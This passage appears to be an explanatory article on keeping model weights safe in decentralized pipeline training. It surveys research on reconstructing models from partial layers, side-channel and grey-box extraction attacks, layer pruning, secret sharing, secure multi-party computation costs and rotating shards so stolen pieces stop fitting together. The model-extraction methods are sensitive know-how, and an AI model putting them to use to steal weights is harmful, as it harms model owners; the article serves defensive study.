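None of this gives the holder of one shard a usable model. A middle stage can't process text directly, because it has no token table, and it can't produce text, because the layers that turn activations into a prediction are at the end of the chain. In the example with 32 equal shards, the holder lacks 15.5 of the 16 gigabytes. Replacing them with random numbers would produce gibberish, since each stage works only with activations in the form that its neighbouring stages were trained to produce.

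A shard can also go out of date. Someone who leaves halfway through training has a stage of an unfinished model, and the other stages continue to change. Only a node that is present when training ends, or that downloads a late snapshot, has the final weights.

Each additional stage still helps the holder. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) tested attacks on image-recognition networks and found that attackers who had recovered more of the layers needed much less data to train an equivalent model.

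## How useful is a partial set of layers to someone who wants the whole model?

Someone who holds six of the seven stages of Pluralis-8B still lacks more than a billion parameters. But a thief doesn't need those exact values, only ones that make the network work again. How hard they are to produce depends on how much the six known stages help. Some researchers have studied this by keeping part of a network and retraining the rest, and others by deleting layers to see which ones the network can do without.

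### A model thief can settle for an approximate copy

A network with slightly wrong weights usually still works, but a key has to be exactly right. If holder 3 in the polynomial example gave 34 instead of 33, the three holders would compute 43 instead of 42, and a safe that opens with 42 would stay shut.

Different weights can even compute the same function. Suppose a tiny network turns an input x into two intermediate numbers, 2x and 5x, and outputs three times the first plus the second, which is 11x. A second network computes 5x first and 2x second, and outputs the first plus three times the second. It also gives 11x for every input, although all four of its weights are different. A real layer has thousands of intermediate numbers, and reordering them in the same way also leaves the output unchanged. The entropy of the missing stages therefore overstates how much the thief has to work out,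 because it includes uncertainty about details that don't affect the model's output.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* measured the gap between an exact and an approximate copy, using a method that code-breakers developed for smart cards. A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it processes. The attacker records the power use while the chip handles a known input (each recording is a trace), guesses a secret number, predicts the traces that guess would produce, and keeps the guess that fits best. With simulated, noise-free traces, the attack recovers the whole key of AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten traces. For a small image-recognition network with about 550,000 weights, 150,000 noise-free traces still left some weights wrong.

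Rounding is one reason an attacker may not recover a weight exactly. In the 16-bit format that the network used, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart. A layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products to a running total. If the total is 9, adding 0.0500 and adding 0.0501 give the same stored result, so two weights with close values can look identical to the attacker. When two weights give the same results, it rarely matters which one the copy has. A copy made from about 5,000 traces recognised images as accurately as the original, in about 84% of cases.

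A thief can also test a copy and repair it. The copies from 6,000 and 7,000 traces were much less accurate because the attack got the sign of every weight for one type of image wrong. With a few labelled images, a thief can see that a copy always fails on one type and fix it by flipping those signs. Someone with too few secret shares can't improve a guess step by step like this.

Even approximate recovery became hard in larger networks. VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 11 layers, required 20,000 traces. For ResNet-18, with 21 layers to extract, 200,000 traces and more than $5,000 of computing were not enough. With realistic noise, 12 million traces yielded exact values for only about a third of the weights in the first layer of another network.

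These difficulties don't protect a shard from the node that holds it, but they make it harder to spy on the other stages. A participant on the internet also rarely has physical access to someone else's computer.

### Keeping the known layers and retraining the rest

Because the power attack works through a network from front to back, it often recovers the early layers well but fails on later ones. The team therefore tested what an attacker could do with the early layers alone. They kept the recovered layers, gave the others fresh starting values and trained the network on at most 50,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. They aimed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original network's accuracy.

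| Network | Layers to extract | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy the copy had to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 | about 550,000 | 84.45% | 83.35% |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 92.78% | 91.68% |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | 92.59% | 91.49% |

For all three networks, an attacker who had more of the layers needed substantially fewer pictures. An attacker can also use a copy to find small changes that make it misclassify a picture, then try the altered picture on the original network. The more original layers the copy contained, the more often the original misclassified the altered pictures too.

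So a partial set of layers can give an attacker a head start, which a set of secret shares below the threshold never does. How large the head start would be in a pipeline is harder to say, because the attacker in this experiment always had the first layers, whereas a node may hold any stage. Pluralis-8B, with 8.6 billion weights, is also more than 700 times as large as the largest of the three networks.

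The experiment also counted pictures rather than computation. That measure suits a thief who lacks data, but the text for training a shared language model may be public. For someone who has the text, the known layers would save money mainly by reducing the number of training steps, because each step still sends the data through the whole network.

### Networks partly hidden in protected hardware

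Researchers have studied a related problem, how companies can put a network on a customer's phone or computer without letting the customer copy it. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't read. Running a whole network there can be up to 50 times slower, so several designs keep only some of the layers inside and run the rest on an ordinary graphics chip, where the owner can read the weights. The owner is then in a similar position to a participant who holds some of the shards.

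Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, attacked five such designs. Their attacker downloads a public network with the same architecture and replaces its weights with the exposed ones wherever possible. The attacker then uses the protected network to label a set of pictures less than 1% the size of its training data, and trains the copy on those labels. They tested all 12 combinations of three image networks and four picture datasets.

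The table shows how accurate the stolen copies were for four of the designs. The fifth disguises the exposed weights instead of hiding layers. The second column gives the average accuracy over all combinations as a multiple of the attacker's accuracy when the whole network was hidden.

| Inside the protected area | Average, relative to hiding everything | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | AlexNet on STL10 |
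|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28 | 95.9% | 76.6% |
| First four layers | 4.03 | 93.9% | 69.1% |
| Last layer | 3.92 | 87.6% | 75.2% |
| Largest 1% of the weights | 3.91 | 89.9% | 73.7% |
| A random 20% of the layers | 3.76 | 92.6% | 37.6% |
| Everything | 1.00 | 19.9% | 15.3% |

Hiding a few layers barely helped on average, but results differed between models. In the test with a random 20% of layers, the copy of ResNet18 was nearly as good as the original, while the copy of AlexNet was only half as accurate. The amount a company would have to hide also varied with the dataset. To reduce theft from AlexNet to the level of a fully hidden network, a design that hides layers starting from the output had to protect all of the computation for two of the image datasets, but only 39% for the other two.

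The factor of about four applies to an attacker with very little data. An attacker who knew none of the private weights and could ask for only a few hundred labels had little chance of success, so any exposed layers made a big difference. Someone with all the training pictures could train a good network without stealing anything, so the exposed layers would only save them effort.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *TEESlice*, an extended version of the same work. Copies of partly hidden networks were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as the baseline, and copies of fully exposed ones were 4.57 times as accurate. They attribute this to designers training the whole network on private data before deciding which layers to hide. By then, training has changed every layer, so every layer contains some of what the company wants to protect. Their design keeps a public network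 fixed as the exposed part and trains only small private additions, which stay inside the protected area. In the 2023 tests, this reduced the average from about four times the baseline to 1.23 times.

Pipeline training divides the network before training starts, as Li and colleagues recommend, but it then trains every stage, so a layer shard resembles the exposed layers in the designs that failed. Under Li and colleagues' solution, participants would hold only layers that were public from the start, and the valuable part would be kept elsewhere.

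### Copying language models with a few missing layers

The closest tests on large language models come from the same kind of setting. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied five models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*. Their attacker knows the architecture, can read every layer except the hidden ones, and can query the complete model. The attacker makes a copy with random values in the hidden layers and trains it on about 51,000 of the model's answers. The team also prepared larger sets of up to 500,000 examples.

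The attacker can train all the layers or only the replacements for the missing ones. A third option is to train the replacements to imitate the missing layers' output directly. A node in a pipeline could attempt this if it managed to match the activations it receives to the original text.

Hiding only the last of Llama2-70B's 80 layers did not prevent copying. The copy scored 73% on commonsense reasoning, compared with 74% for the original. It did worse on world knowledge, with 40% against 53%, and on mathematics, with 42% against 53%. Many buyers might still accept the copy at a lower price.

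Hiding the first two of the 80 layers protected the model far better than hiding the last two. With the first two hidden, the attacker's copy was about as bad as one made without any of the original layers, even though the attacker had the other 78. In the workshop paper *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues reported that hiding a single well-chosen layer of Llama2-7B protected it about as well as hiding all 32.

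Huang and colleagues explain this by how errors grow. Later layers can amplify a mistake in an early layer, while a mistake near the end has few layers left to pass through. They proved a version of this for a simplified network with infinitely many layers. If the attacker gets one sufficiently early layer wrong, the final output loses almost all the differences between the words of a text. The theorem doesn't give the position of the critical layer in a real model, so they found it by measurement.

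The attackers' different ways of filling the gaps probably explain why this result differs from those for image networks, where hiding the first four layers achieved almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues used layers from a public network, and the protected network had also started from a public one, so the replacements were probably close to the hidden originals. Huang and colleagues started from random values. A pipeline that trains a model from scratch is more like Huang's case. If the participants begin with a public model, or if a thief has an old snapshot of the missing stage, Zhang's case may be the better guide.

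The failure with 78 known layers shows only that they are not enough of a head start for an attacker with 51,000 examples. Training a large language model takes billions of words, so such an attacker couldn't train one from scratch. The test doesn't show whether the 78 layers would save 5% or 95% of the computation for an attacker who has the full training data and can train for weeks.

### Layers that a network can do without

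If a network works almost as well without a certain layer, a thief may not need to replace it. Many layers of a language model are dispensable in this sense, because each layer reads a list of numbers, works out a correction and adds it to the list. The final list is

x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L

where x₀ represents the input text, each f is the correction from one layer and L is the number of layers. Removing a layer deletes one term from the sum. It also changes the later corrections, since each layer works from the sum so far, but if the deleted term was small, the later layers may hardly notice.

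Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They cut out the block whose output differed least from its input, connected the layers on either side, and trained the model a little more on ordinary web text to compensate for the cut. This training used at most 328 million tokens and fitted on one graphics card.

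Gromov and colleagues could remove up to about half of the layers in Llama-2-70B, about 35% in Mistral-7B and about 20% in an early family of Qwen models before scores on general-knowledge questions collapsed. But after the pruned models were repaired with further training, their next-token prediction still worsened steadily with each removed layer, and removing any layers hurt performance on reasoning tasks. The researchers conclude that the early layers matter most for stored knowledge and that later ones help with harder reasoning. They also warn against ever removing the final layer.

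Another method from 2024, ShortGPT, scores each layer by how much it changes its input. A layer whose output is almost the same as its input should be safe to remove, as Viespoli and Nanni (2026) explain in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*. They applied this idea to image models and removed 20% of the 40 blocks of one, DINOv2, without retraining, and it lost less than 1% of its accuracy. Other models behaved differently, and rules derived from language models didn't carry over reliably.

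The apparent number of spare layers also depends on the test. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares two ways to check whether two layers do the same job. The replacement test copies one layer's weights over the other's. The interchange test swaps the two layers' positions, so both still run. Garcia used the results to choose layers for removal and measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of equally likely options for the next token.

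In Qwen3-8B, removing three layers chosen by the interchange test raised perplexity by 10.2%, while removing three chosen by the replacement test raised it by 48.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were effectively the same, at 40.3% and 39.1%. Removing three of the layers with the lowest ShortGPT scores from Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity by 489.5%, compared with 40.4% for three random layers. A claim that a certain share of a model is redundant therefore needs to name the model and the test.

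Garcia sometimes removes five consecutive layers of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, or 16%. This looks much like losing one of seven equal pipeline stages, which would hold 14% of the layers.

| Layers removed (counting from 0) | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.31 | |
| 2 to 6 | 71.84 | 765% |
| 7 to 11 | 15.35 | 85% |
| 22 to 26 | 15.37 | 85% |

A thief who lacked one of the later blocks could leave it out and still have a model that predicts text, although much less well than the original. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, 200 steps of light retraining recovered 48 to 60% of the loss from removing layers. Without layers 2 to 6, the model was close to useless. GPT-2-Medium, an older and smaller model, showed a similar pattern. Neighbouring layers in the middle were nearly interchangeable, while replacing the first or last layer with any other changed the predictions drastically.

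These results suggest that a group of nodes holding 12 of 13 stages might already have a working but worse model if the missing stage were in the middle. Missing the first stage would be more serious, because that stage normally holds the token table as well as the early layers.

### Why removal says little about retraining

A removal experiment takes away part of a complete model, so the remaining layers have all trained together. This reasonably approximates the situation of a thief who has most of the stages. It provides almost no evidence about a thief who has one stage out of seven and would have to build the other six.

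The researchers could also inspect every layer before deciding which to cut. A thief can't choose the missing layers this way, and a stage that nobody will sell may be important.

The damage from removing a layer also doesn't show how hard that layer is to rebuild. A network may fail without its second layer because all the later layers need input in a certain form. Training a new second layer with those later layers in place might restore that form quickly, or it might not. The failed copies of Llama2-70B suggest that 51,000 examples are too few, but even the team's largest set, with 500,000, is tiny next to the text used to train a model of this size. Conversely, a network may lose little quality without a middle layer and still need long training to regain it. Gromov and colleagues used small additions to the existing weights to repair their models, but the models didn't fully recover.

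None of these studies isolates plain layer shards in a language model with a billion weights or more, and no other published test that does so has turned up. Such a test would give an attacker some stages of a finished model and the training text, but no access to the complete model. It would then compare the computation needed to match the original with that needed to train from scratch. Long and colleagues counted computation on a model of about this size, but their attacker had pieces of every stage and had to make mismatched pieces fit together.

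## Could the weights be divided into real secret shares and still be trained?

Developers could try replacing layer shards with secret shares, because a shard gives its holder a head start of unknown size and too few secret shares give none. This works for weights that are only stored on a disk, and it adds little overhead. A network can also run on shares, but slowly, and training one takes even more work.

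### Storing a model in shares

Perfect shares of Pluralis-8B would take up about 17 gigabytes each. Shamir wanted to encrypt the data in the usual way and use his scheme to protect the smaller encryption key. Krawczyk's *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993) extended this idea by also dividing the encrypted data among the holders.

The dealer encrypts the weights with a random key, then cuts the encrypted weights into fragments with enough redundancy that any group that meets the threshold can restore them. The dealer splits the key with Shamir's scheme and gives each holder one fragment and one share of the key.

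To make the fragments, the dealer can use the polynomial from the earlier example without any random numbers. If the ciphertext contains the numbers 42, 17 and 58, the dealer uses all three as coefficients. The five holders again receive 20, 17, 33, 68 and 25, and any three holders can work out all three ciphertext numbers. One or two holders learn something about the ciphertext, but this doesn't help them without the key.

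If any three of five holders can recover the weights, each stores a third of the ciphertext and a key share of a few dozen bytes. For Pluralis-8B, that is about 5.7 gigabytes per holder and 29 in total, compared with 86 for perfect shares. If seven holders all had to take part, each would store about 2.5 gigabytes, the size of an average stage in the real run, and six of them together would still have nothing they could use.

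The guarantee is computational, because shares smaller than the secret can't provide perfect secrecy. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key, but a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to try in practice. Krawczyk proved that anyone who could distinguish two secrets using too few shares could also break the cipher. He preferred this guarantee to ramp schemes, because we can easily measure how many bits a ramp scheme leaks but not how much those bits help an attacker.

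A training network could store its snapshots this way so a thief who broke into the storage couldn't read them. But a node can't work with weights encrypted this way. Someone first has to restore the key and decrypt the node's stage, after which the node holds an ordinary layer shard.

### Adding numbers that nobody sees

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties calculate with secret-shared numbers without combining the shares. According to Lindell's *Secure Multiparty Computation*, privacy in MPC requires that the parties learn their output and nothing else.

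Addition is easy with the additive shares described earlier. Suppose three nodes compute changes of 3, −1 and 4 to the same weight, and only the total should be revealed. Each node splits its number into three shares modulo 97, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two nodes.

| Change | Node A receives | Node B receives | Node C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| −1 (as 96) | 10 | 70 | 16 |
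| 4 | 88 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 41 | 7 | 55 |

Each node announces only the total of its column. The three totals add up to 103, which wraps to 6, the correct sum. A learns nothing about B's change beyond what it can work out from the sum, but A and B together could subtract their own changes from the sum and find C's.

This is secure aggregation, which combines model updates from many participants without exposing any individual update. The protocol in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) uses encryption instead. Each training party holds a share of a key, and a central server averages the encrypted parameters of some layers.

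In a pipeline, secure aggregation could hide what each replica of a stage contributes to the average, but not the stage's weights, because every replica needs the averaged weights to keep working.

### Multiplying two shared numbers

A layer mostly multiplies weights by activations and adds up the results. If the weights are public, each party can multiply its share of the activation by the weight on its own. If the weight is secret too, neither party can compute its share of the product alone. Suppose the weight is 12 and the activation is 5, both shared modulo 97. Party A has 58 as its share of the weight and 30 as its share of the activation, and party B has 51 and 72. The full product includes 58 × 72 and 51 × 30, and neither party has both numbers for either of these.

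*SecureRouter* (2026) describes the usual solution, a Beaver triple. Before the calculation, someone picks two random numbers a and b, multiplies them to get c, and gives the parties shares of all three. The parties then subtract a from the weight and b from the activation, share by share, and reveal the two differences to each other.

| | True value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 12 | 58 | 51 |
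| Activation | 5 | 30 | 72 |
| a | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| b | 77 | 90 | 84 |
| c = a × b | 73 | 60 | 13 |
| Weight − a | 69 | 43 | 26 |
| Activation − b | 25 | 37 | 85 |

Both parties now know 69 and 25. The weight is a + 69 and the activation is b + 25, so their product is

(a + 69)(b + 25) = c + 69b + 25a + 69 × 25

Each party works out its part of the right-hand side from its own shares, and A adds the last term:

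A: 60 + 69 × 90 + 25 × 15 + 69 × 25 = 8,370, which wraps to 28
B: 13 + 69 × 84 + 25 × 25 = 6,434, which wraps to 32

The results are shares of 60, the correct product. The parties learn nothing about the weight from the 69, because a was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 96. They can use each triple only once, just as a dealer needs new random numbers for every secret.

Each multiplication uses up one triple and takes one round of messages. The parties can do many multiplications in the same round, so the number of rounds depends on how many steps must be done in sequence. The traffic still grows with the size of the network.

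Each party also has to do the computation for the whole network, while a pipeline node does it only for its own stage. MPC systems often use 64-bit numbers, and at that size one party's share of Pluralis-8B would take about 69 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card can store.

### Comparisons and curves

Networks also need functions that aren't sums or products. An activation function such as GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost 0. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, which requires a maximum, exponentials and a division.

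*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds these functions from simpler operations. For GELU, it uses a polynomial between −4 and 4 and a simple rule outside that range. The parties compare numbers to select the formula, and the comparison results also stay in shares. For each comparison, the parties convert their shares into shares of the individual bits and evaluate a logic circuit, which takes several rounds.

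This reverses the usual pattern on an ordinary computer, where multiplying by the weights takes most of the time. When Xie and colleagues profiled a training step made of standard MPC operations, matrix products caused only 9% of the traffic. Their base weights were public, so most of those products needed no messages. A group training a secret model from scratch would need triples for every matrix product, because the weights would be secret too.

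### Who must not collude

A and B can recover the weight by adding their shares. The dealer who made the triple can also recover it with B's help. The dealer knows that a is 40, so if B passes on the 69, the dealer adds the two and gets 109, which wraps to 12. Xie and colleagues assume a dealer who colludes with neither party. *CrypTen* (2021), the software framework they built their system on, also relied on a trusted third party for triples because it was faster.

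With an honest dealer and truly random triples, the multiplication is information-theoretically secure against A or B alone. Three or more parties can get this kind of security without a dealer if only a strict minority colludes. *Security, Fault-Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) explains that when most parties may be dishonest, general MPC is impossible without extra help, such as noisy communication channels or unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve. A protocol must not let a minority work out anyone's input, so an honest minority holds too little information to keep the dishonest parties' inputs in the calculation.

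Two parties without a dealer therefore need computational security. The training method in *Pencil* (2024) relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, and oblivious transfer, in which a receiver gets one of two messages without the sender finding out which.

Most systems also assume that the parties are semi-honest, meaning they follow the instructions but try to learn secrets from what they see. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) covers 62 systems, of which 55 make this assumption and only four defend against parties who break the rules. In the multiplication above, B could add 1 to its final share and turn 60 into 61, and A wouldn't notice. Strangers on the internet may well break the rules, and protecting against this adds considerable overhead.

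MPC also protects only the values that stay in shares. Several methods for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, reveal some intermediate results to the data owner. Xie and colleagues tested whether the data owner could copy the model owner's private adapter, a small set of extra weights. From the activations for a single batch of 32 texts, they made a copy that gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test texts for one task.

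That overstates the damage somewhat, because on three of the four tasks, a model that the data owner trained without any of this information agreed with the original on up to 92.2% of the texts. On the hardest task, the attack raised agreement from at most 72.4% to between 82.9% and 93.0%. The attacker also had the whole public base model and needed to rebuild only the adapter, so the result doesn't show that a pipeline node could rebuild a neighbouring stage from its activations.

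### The cost of running a language model on shares

Developers have greatly reduced the traffic. According to the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a 2022 system sent 281 gigabytes to process one input with BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights. SIGMA, a 2023 system, sent 0.99 gigabytes, but its published figures exclude the earlier phase in which a dealer prepares large keys.

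The models have grown more slowly. Das and colleagues found that the largest network anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, and then stopped growing. Teams that ran larger models in 2025 and 2026 made compromises. One used a 16.4-billion-weight model that activates only about 2.8 billion weights for each token, and another encrypted only part of a 70-billion-weight model.

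The table shows the resources needed to produce one token. Das and colleagues took the middle columns from published tests on models with 7 to 13 billion weights and used those results to project the last column.

| System and parties | Time | Traffic | Projected time for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties and a dealer, without preparation | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | about 2 minutes |
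| PUMA: three parties, 20 Gbps network | 164 s | 2.1 GB | about 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee: two parties, ordinary processors | 832 s | 5.6 GB | about 2.3 hours |

The rows are not a ranking of the methods, because the tests differ in hardware, assumptions and what they count. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems had directly comparable published results.

An ordinary GPU server takes tens of milliseconds per token to run a model with 70 billion weights, so the protected versions are roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. Over a 100 Mbps internet connection, their traffic alone would take 24 to 77 minutes per token.

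Recent improvements leave most of this gap in place. *EncFormer* (2026) reports speedups of 1.3 to 9.8 times over earlier systems that combine MPC with homomorphic encryption. *FuseFSS* (2026) still treats SIGMA as the best system of its type.

### The cost of training on shares

Small networks can already be trained on secret shares. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), three parties trained a small network that finds rare cells linked to disease. Twenty passes through the data took about 20 minutes on a 5 Gbps network and 45 minutes at 1 Gbps. *Spin* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2024) could train image-recognition networks even with a dishonest majority, but it ran its 18.9-million-weight transformer without training it.

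*SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports the time and traffic needed to fine-tune all the weights of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 layers and about 355 million weights. Training it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones took 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes of traffic, using A100 graphics cards and a 3 Gbps connection. The single-step figures need more caution because the reported traffic for texts of 512 tokens, 970 gigabytes in about 11 minutes, is roughly four times what the connection could carry.

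Xie and colleagues cut the same task to 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes per party, mainly by keeping far less secret. The base model is public, and only the last eight of its 24 blocks run on shares. The adapter adds small tables to two parts of each of these eight blocks, about 131,000 weights in total. Pluralis-8B has about 65,000 times as many weights.

Xie and colleagues also had to deal with a rounding problem. MPC works with scaled whole numbers, so the parties must shorten the result after every multiplication. The method that takes the least work is for each party to cut digits from its own share. For a product of about 1, this goes wrong roughly once in two billion times, and the result is then off by more than four billion. A training step does this millions of times, so the researchers had the parties discard any step with implausibly large gradients, without learning which steps those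 were. The parties discarded about 10% of the steps when training on film reviews and half of them on the longer restaurant and shop reviews. The accuracy was still within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of ordinary training.

The table shows the resources needed for one training step on 32 texts. The slower connection, with a 40-millisecond delay, is more like an internet connection.

| Task | Average length | Time at 3 Gbps | Time at 200 Mbps | Traffic per party |
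|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 17 tokens | 60 s | 664 s | 25.9 GB |
| News topics | 56 tokens | 146 s | 1,634 s | 71.5 GB |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 68 tokens | 234 s | 2,464 s | 114.2 GB |
| Restaurant and shop reviews | 100 tokens | 283 s | 3,029 s | 136.9 GB |

This comes to 40 to 53 megabytes per token. An ordinary pipeline with the same width and 16-bit numbers sends 2 kilobytes of activations per token forward across a stage boundary and 2 kilobytes of gradients back. MPC therefore sends about 10,000 times as much, and Pluralis Research's compression of the pipeline traffic would widen the gap.

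Each token takes about a tenth of a second on the fast connection and about one second on the slow one. A billion tokens is a small amount for training a language model from scratch, but it would take around three years at the first speed and more than 29 years at the second. A larger model with secret weights would take longer.

Many groups of parties could work in parallel on different texts. If all 330 nodes of the Pluralis-8B run took part, they could form 165 pairs, each with a complete set of shares. But then any pair could recover the model by combining its shares. Someone who controlled a tenth of the nodes, placed at random, would on average control both nodes in one or two pairs. The same person would probably also have a node in all seven stages of a plain pipeline.

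Groups of ten, with all ten shares needed, would be much safer, because the chance that this person owned an entire group would be a few in a billion. But 330 nodes would form only 33 groups, every member would have to do the calculation for the whole network, and the ten would have to exchange messages at every multiplication.

Long and colleagues rejected cryptographic solutions for their protocol because of the extra constraints and the prohibitive overhead at scale. The measurements support that decision for training a large model over the internet. The case for MPC is stronger when a small part of the model is secret and the rest is public, as in Xie and colleagues' tests, but strangers who train a model from scratch don't start with a public model.

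### Encrypted calculation and protected chips

Fully homomorphic encryption avoids most of the traffic, because one computer does the whole calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* reports that one such system needed only 0.16 gigabytes of traffic for BERT-base. But the computation is slow. Das and colleagues put the same system at 52 seconds per token for a larger language model when it processes 32 requests together, and at about 28 minutes for a single request. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) applies the method to running, but not training, a model about the size of Pluralis-8B. The security is computational, and whoever has the decryption key can read everything, so the participants would have to split the key among themselves. Protected hardware, the isolated areas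 of a processor described earlier, is much faster. Even the 50-fold slowdown for running a whole network in such an area is small compared with MPC. But the participants must trust the manufacturer instead of a mathematical proof. If the chip has a flaw, or if someone gets hold of the manufacturer's keys, an owner may be able to read the weights.

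## Can shards be changed over time so that they no longer fit together?

Secret shares hide the weights but make training far too slow, so Long and colleagues leave all the shards readable and keep changing them. Each node can still run its stage, and the whole network gives the same answers as before. But a shard copied on Monday doesn't work with a neighbouring shard copied on Thursday. Long and colleagues call the result an Unextractable Protocol Model, and they published the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

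The method targets a thief who repeatedly leaves the network and rejoins under a new name, copying a different shard each time. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Suppose a pipeline has 32 stages with 10 replicas each, and the thief runs one in every 1,000 nodes. Each time the network assigns places, the thief has about a 1% chance of getting any particular stage. After 1,000 rounds of assignment, the thief has a 99.9% chance of having copied all 32 stages.

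Old shards go out of date on their own while training continues. Once training ends, a full set of shards makes up the complete model, no matter how long the set took to collect.

### A rotation between two stages

Suppose stage 4 ends with a small table of weights, V, and stage 5 begins with another, U. Only two numbers pass between the stages for each token.

To multiply a list of two numbers by a table (a matrix), we multiply the first row by the first number and the second row by the second number, then add the results. The rows of V are (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the rows of U are (1, 4) and (2, 1). Stage 4 multiplies the list (1, 2) by V and gets 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) = (2, 7). Stage 5 multiplies this by U and gets 2 × (1, 4) + 7 × (2, 1) = (16, 15).

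A node on stage 4 now draws a random matrix T₁ that has an inverse, which is a second matrix that undoes the first. Here T₁ has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). It rotates a pair of numbers, seen as a point on a map, by about 53 degrees. The inverse, T₁⁻¹, rotates it back. The two cancel, so the nodes can insert them between V and U:

V · U = V · T₁ · T₁⁻¹ · U = (V T₁) · (T₁⁻¹ U)

Stage 4 replaces V with V T₁, stage 5 replaces U with T₁⁻¹ U, and both nodes delete T₁. They later do the same with a new matrix T₂, this time a quarter turn, without first removing T₁. In the table, a slash separates the two rows of each matrix.

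| Transforms so far | V | U | Activations passed on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1 / 0, 3 | 1, 4 / 2, 1 | (2, 7) | (16, 15) |
| T₁ | 0.4, 2.2 / −2.4, 1.8 | −1, 1.6 / 2, 3.8 | (−4.4, 5.8) | (16, 15) |
| T₁ and T₂ | −2.2, 0.4 / −1.8, −2.4 | −2, −3.8 / −1, 1.6 | (−5.8, −4.4) | (16, 15) |

Each transform changes the weights and activations but not the result. A thief who copied V before the first transform and U after the second would get 2 × (−2, −3.8) + 7 × (−1, 1.6) = (−11, 3.6) instead of (16, 15).

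This works only if at least one side of every boundary has real weights to absorb the transform. If the transforms went only into extra matrices that nodes had added, a thief could discard those matrices without losing anything.

### The bridge matrix

The thief could repair the mismatch with a single matrix that converts the old activations into ones that the new U works with. Long and colleagues call it the bridge matrix. In the example it is T₁T₂, with rows (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). It turns (2, 7) into (−5.8, −4.4), and the new U then gives (16, 15) again.

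The thief knows part of the bridge between the two copies, because whoever held stage 5 during the second transform received T₂, and a dishonest node can keep it instead of deleting it. If the copies were only one transform apart, T₂ would be the whole bridge, so new nodes have to wait for two transforms before they get a stage.

In the two-number example, the thief could guess the combined effect of T₁ and T₂, which is a single rotation of about 143 degrees. Searching in steps of one degree takes at most 360 tries. More transforms wouldn't help, because any number of rotations adds up to a single rotation.

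The protection comes from the width of the network. Long and colleagues mostly use orthogonal matrices, which are rotations or mirror images of rotations. An orthogonal matrix for lists of d numbers has d(d − 1)/2 numbers that can be chosen freely. That is 1 for pairs, 3 for triples and 2,096,128 for lists of 2,048 numbers, the width of Llama 3.2 1B, a language model they used in their tests. Two million numbers are too many to find by trying combinations.

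Even so, a layer of Llama 3.2 1B has about 61 million weights, and the bridge at one boundary has only about 3% as many unknown numbers. A thief with two mismatched layers therefore has nearly all the information in them, but lacks the relation between their coordinates.

### Why a stage has to come from a single moment

In a plain chain of layers, a thief could combine parts of two copies of the same stage, because the first tables in a stage depend on the transforms at its front boundary and the last tables depend on those at its back boundary. For example, a thief with copies of stage 5 from Monday and Thursday could use the front tables from Monday's copy with Monday's stage 4, and the back tables from Thursday's copy with Thursday's stage 6.

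Language models prevent this because each layer adds its correction to the list it received. The route that carries the original list past the layer's calculation is a skip connection. The received list is in the coordinates of the front boundary, but the layer has to pass on its output in the coordinates of the back boundary. The node therefore stores a matrix Q that converts the list on its way past, and each new pair of transforms changes it:

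new Q = T_front⁻¹ · old Q · T_back

If the transforms at the front add up to a turn of 143 degrees and those at the back to 20 degrees, Q turns the list by −123 degrees. No part of Q belongs to only one boundary, so no Q fits both Monday's front tables and Thursday's back tables. Each stage has to match the stages on both sides of it, and those stages have to match their own neighbours.

A layer in a modern language model has two skip connections, one around attention and one around the rest of the calculation, so it needs a third transform in the middle. The method adds four matrices of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers to each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Two are for the skip connections, and the other two are for a step that rescales each list by its length, which would go wrong if a transform changed the length.

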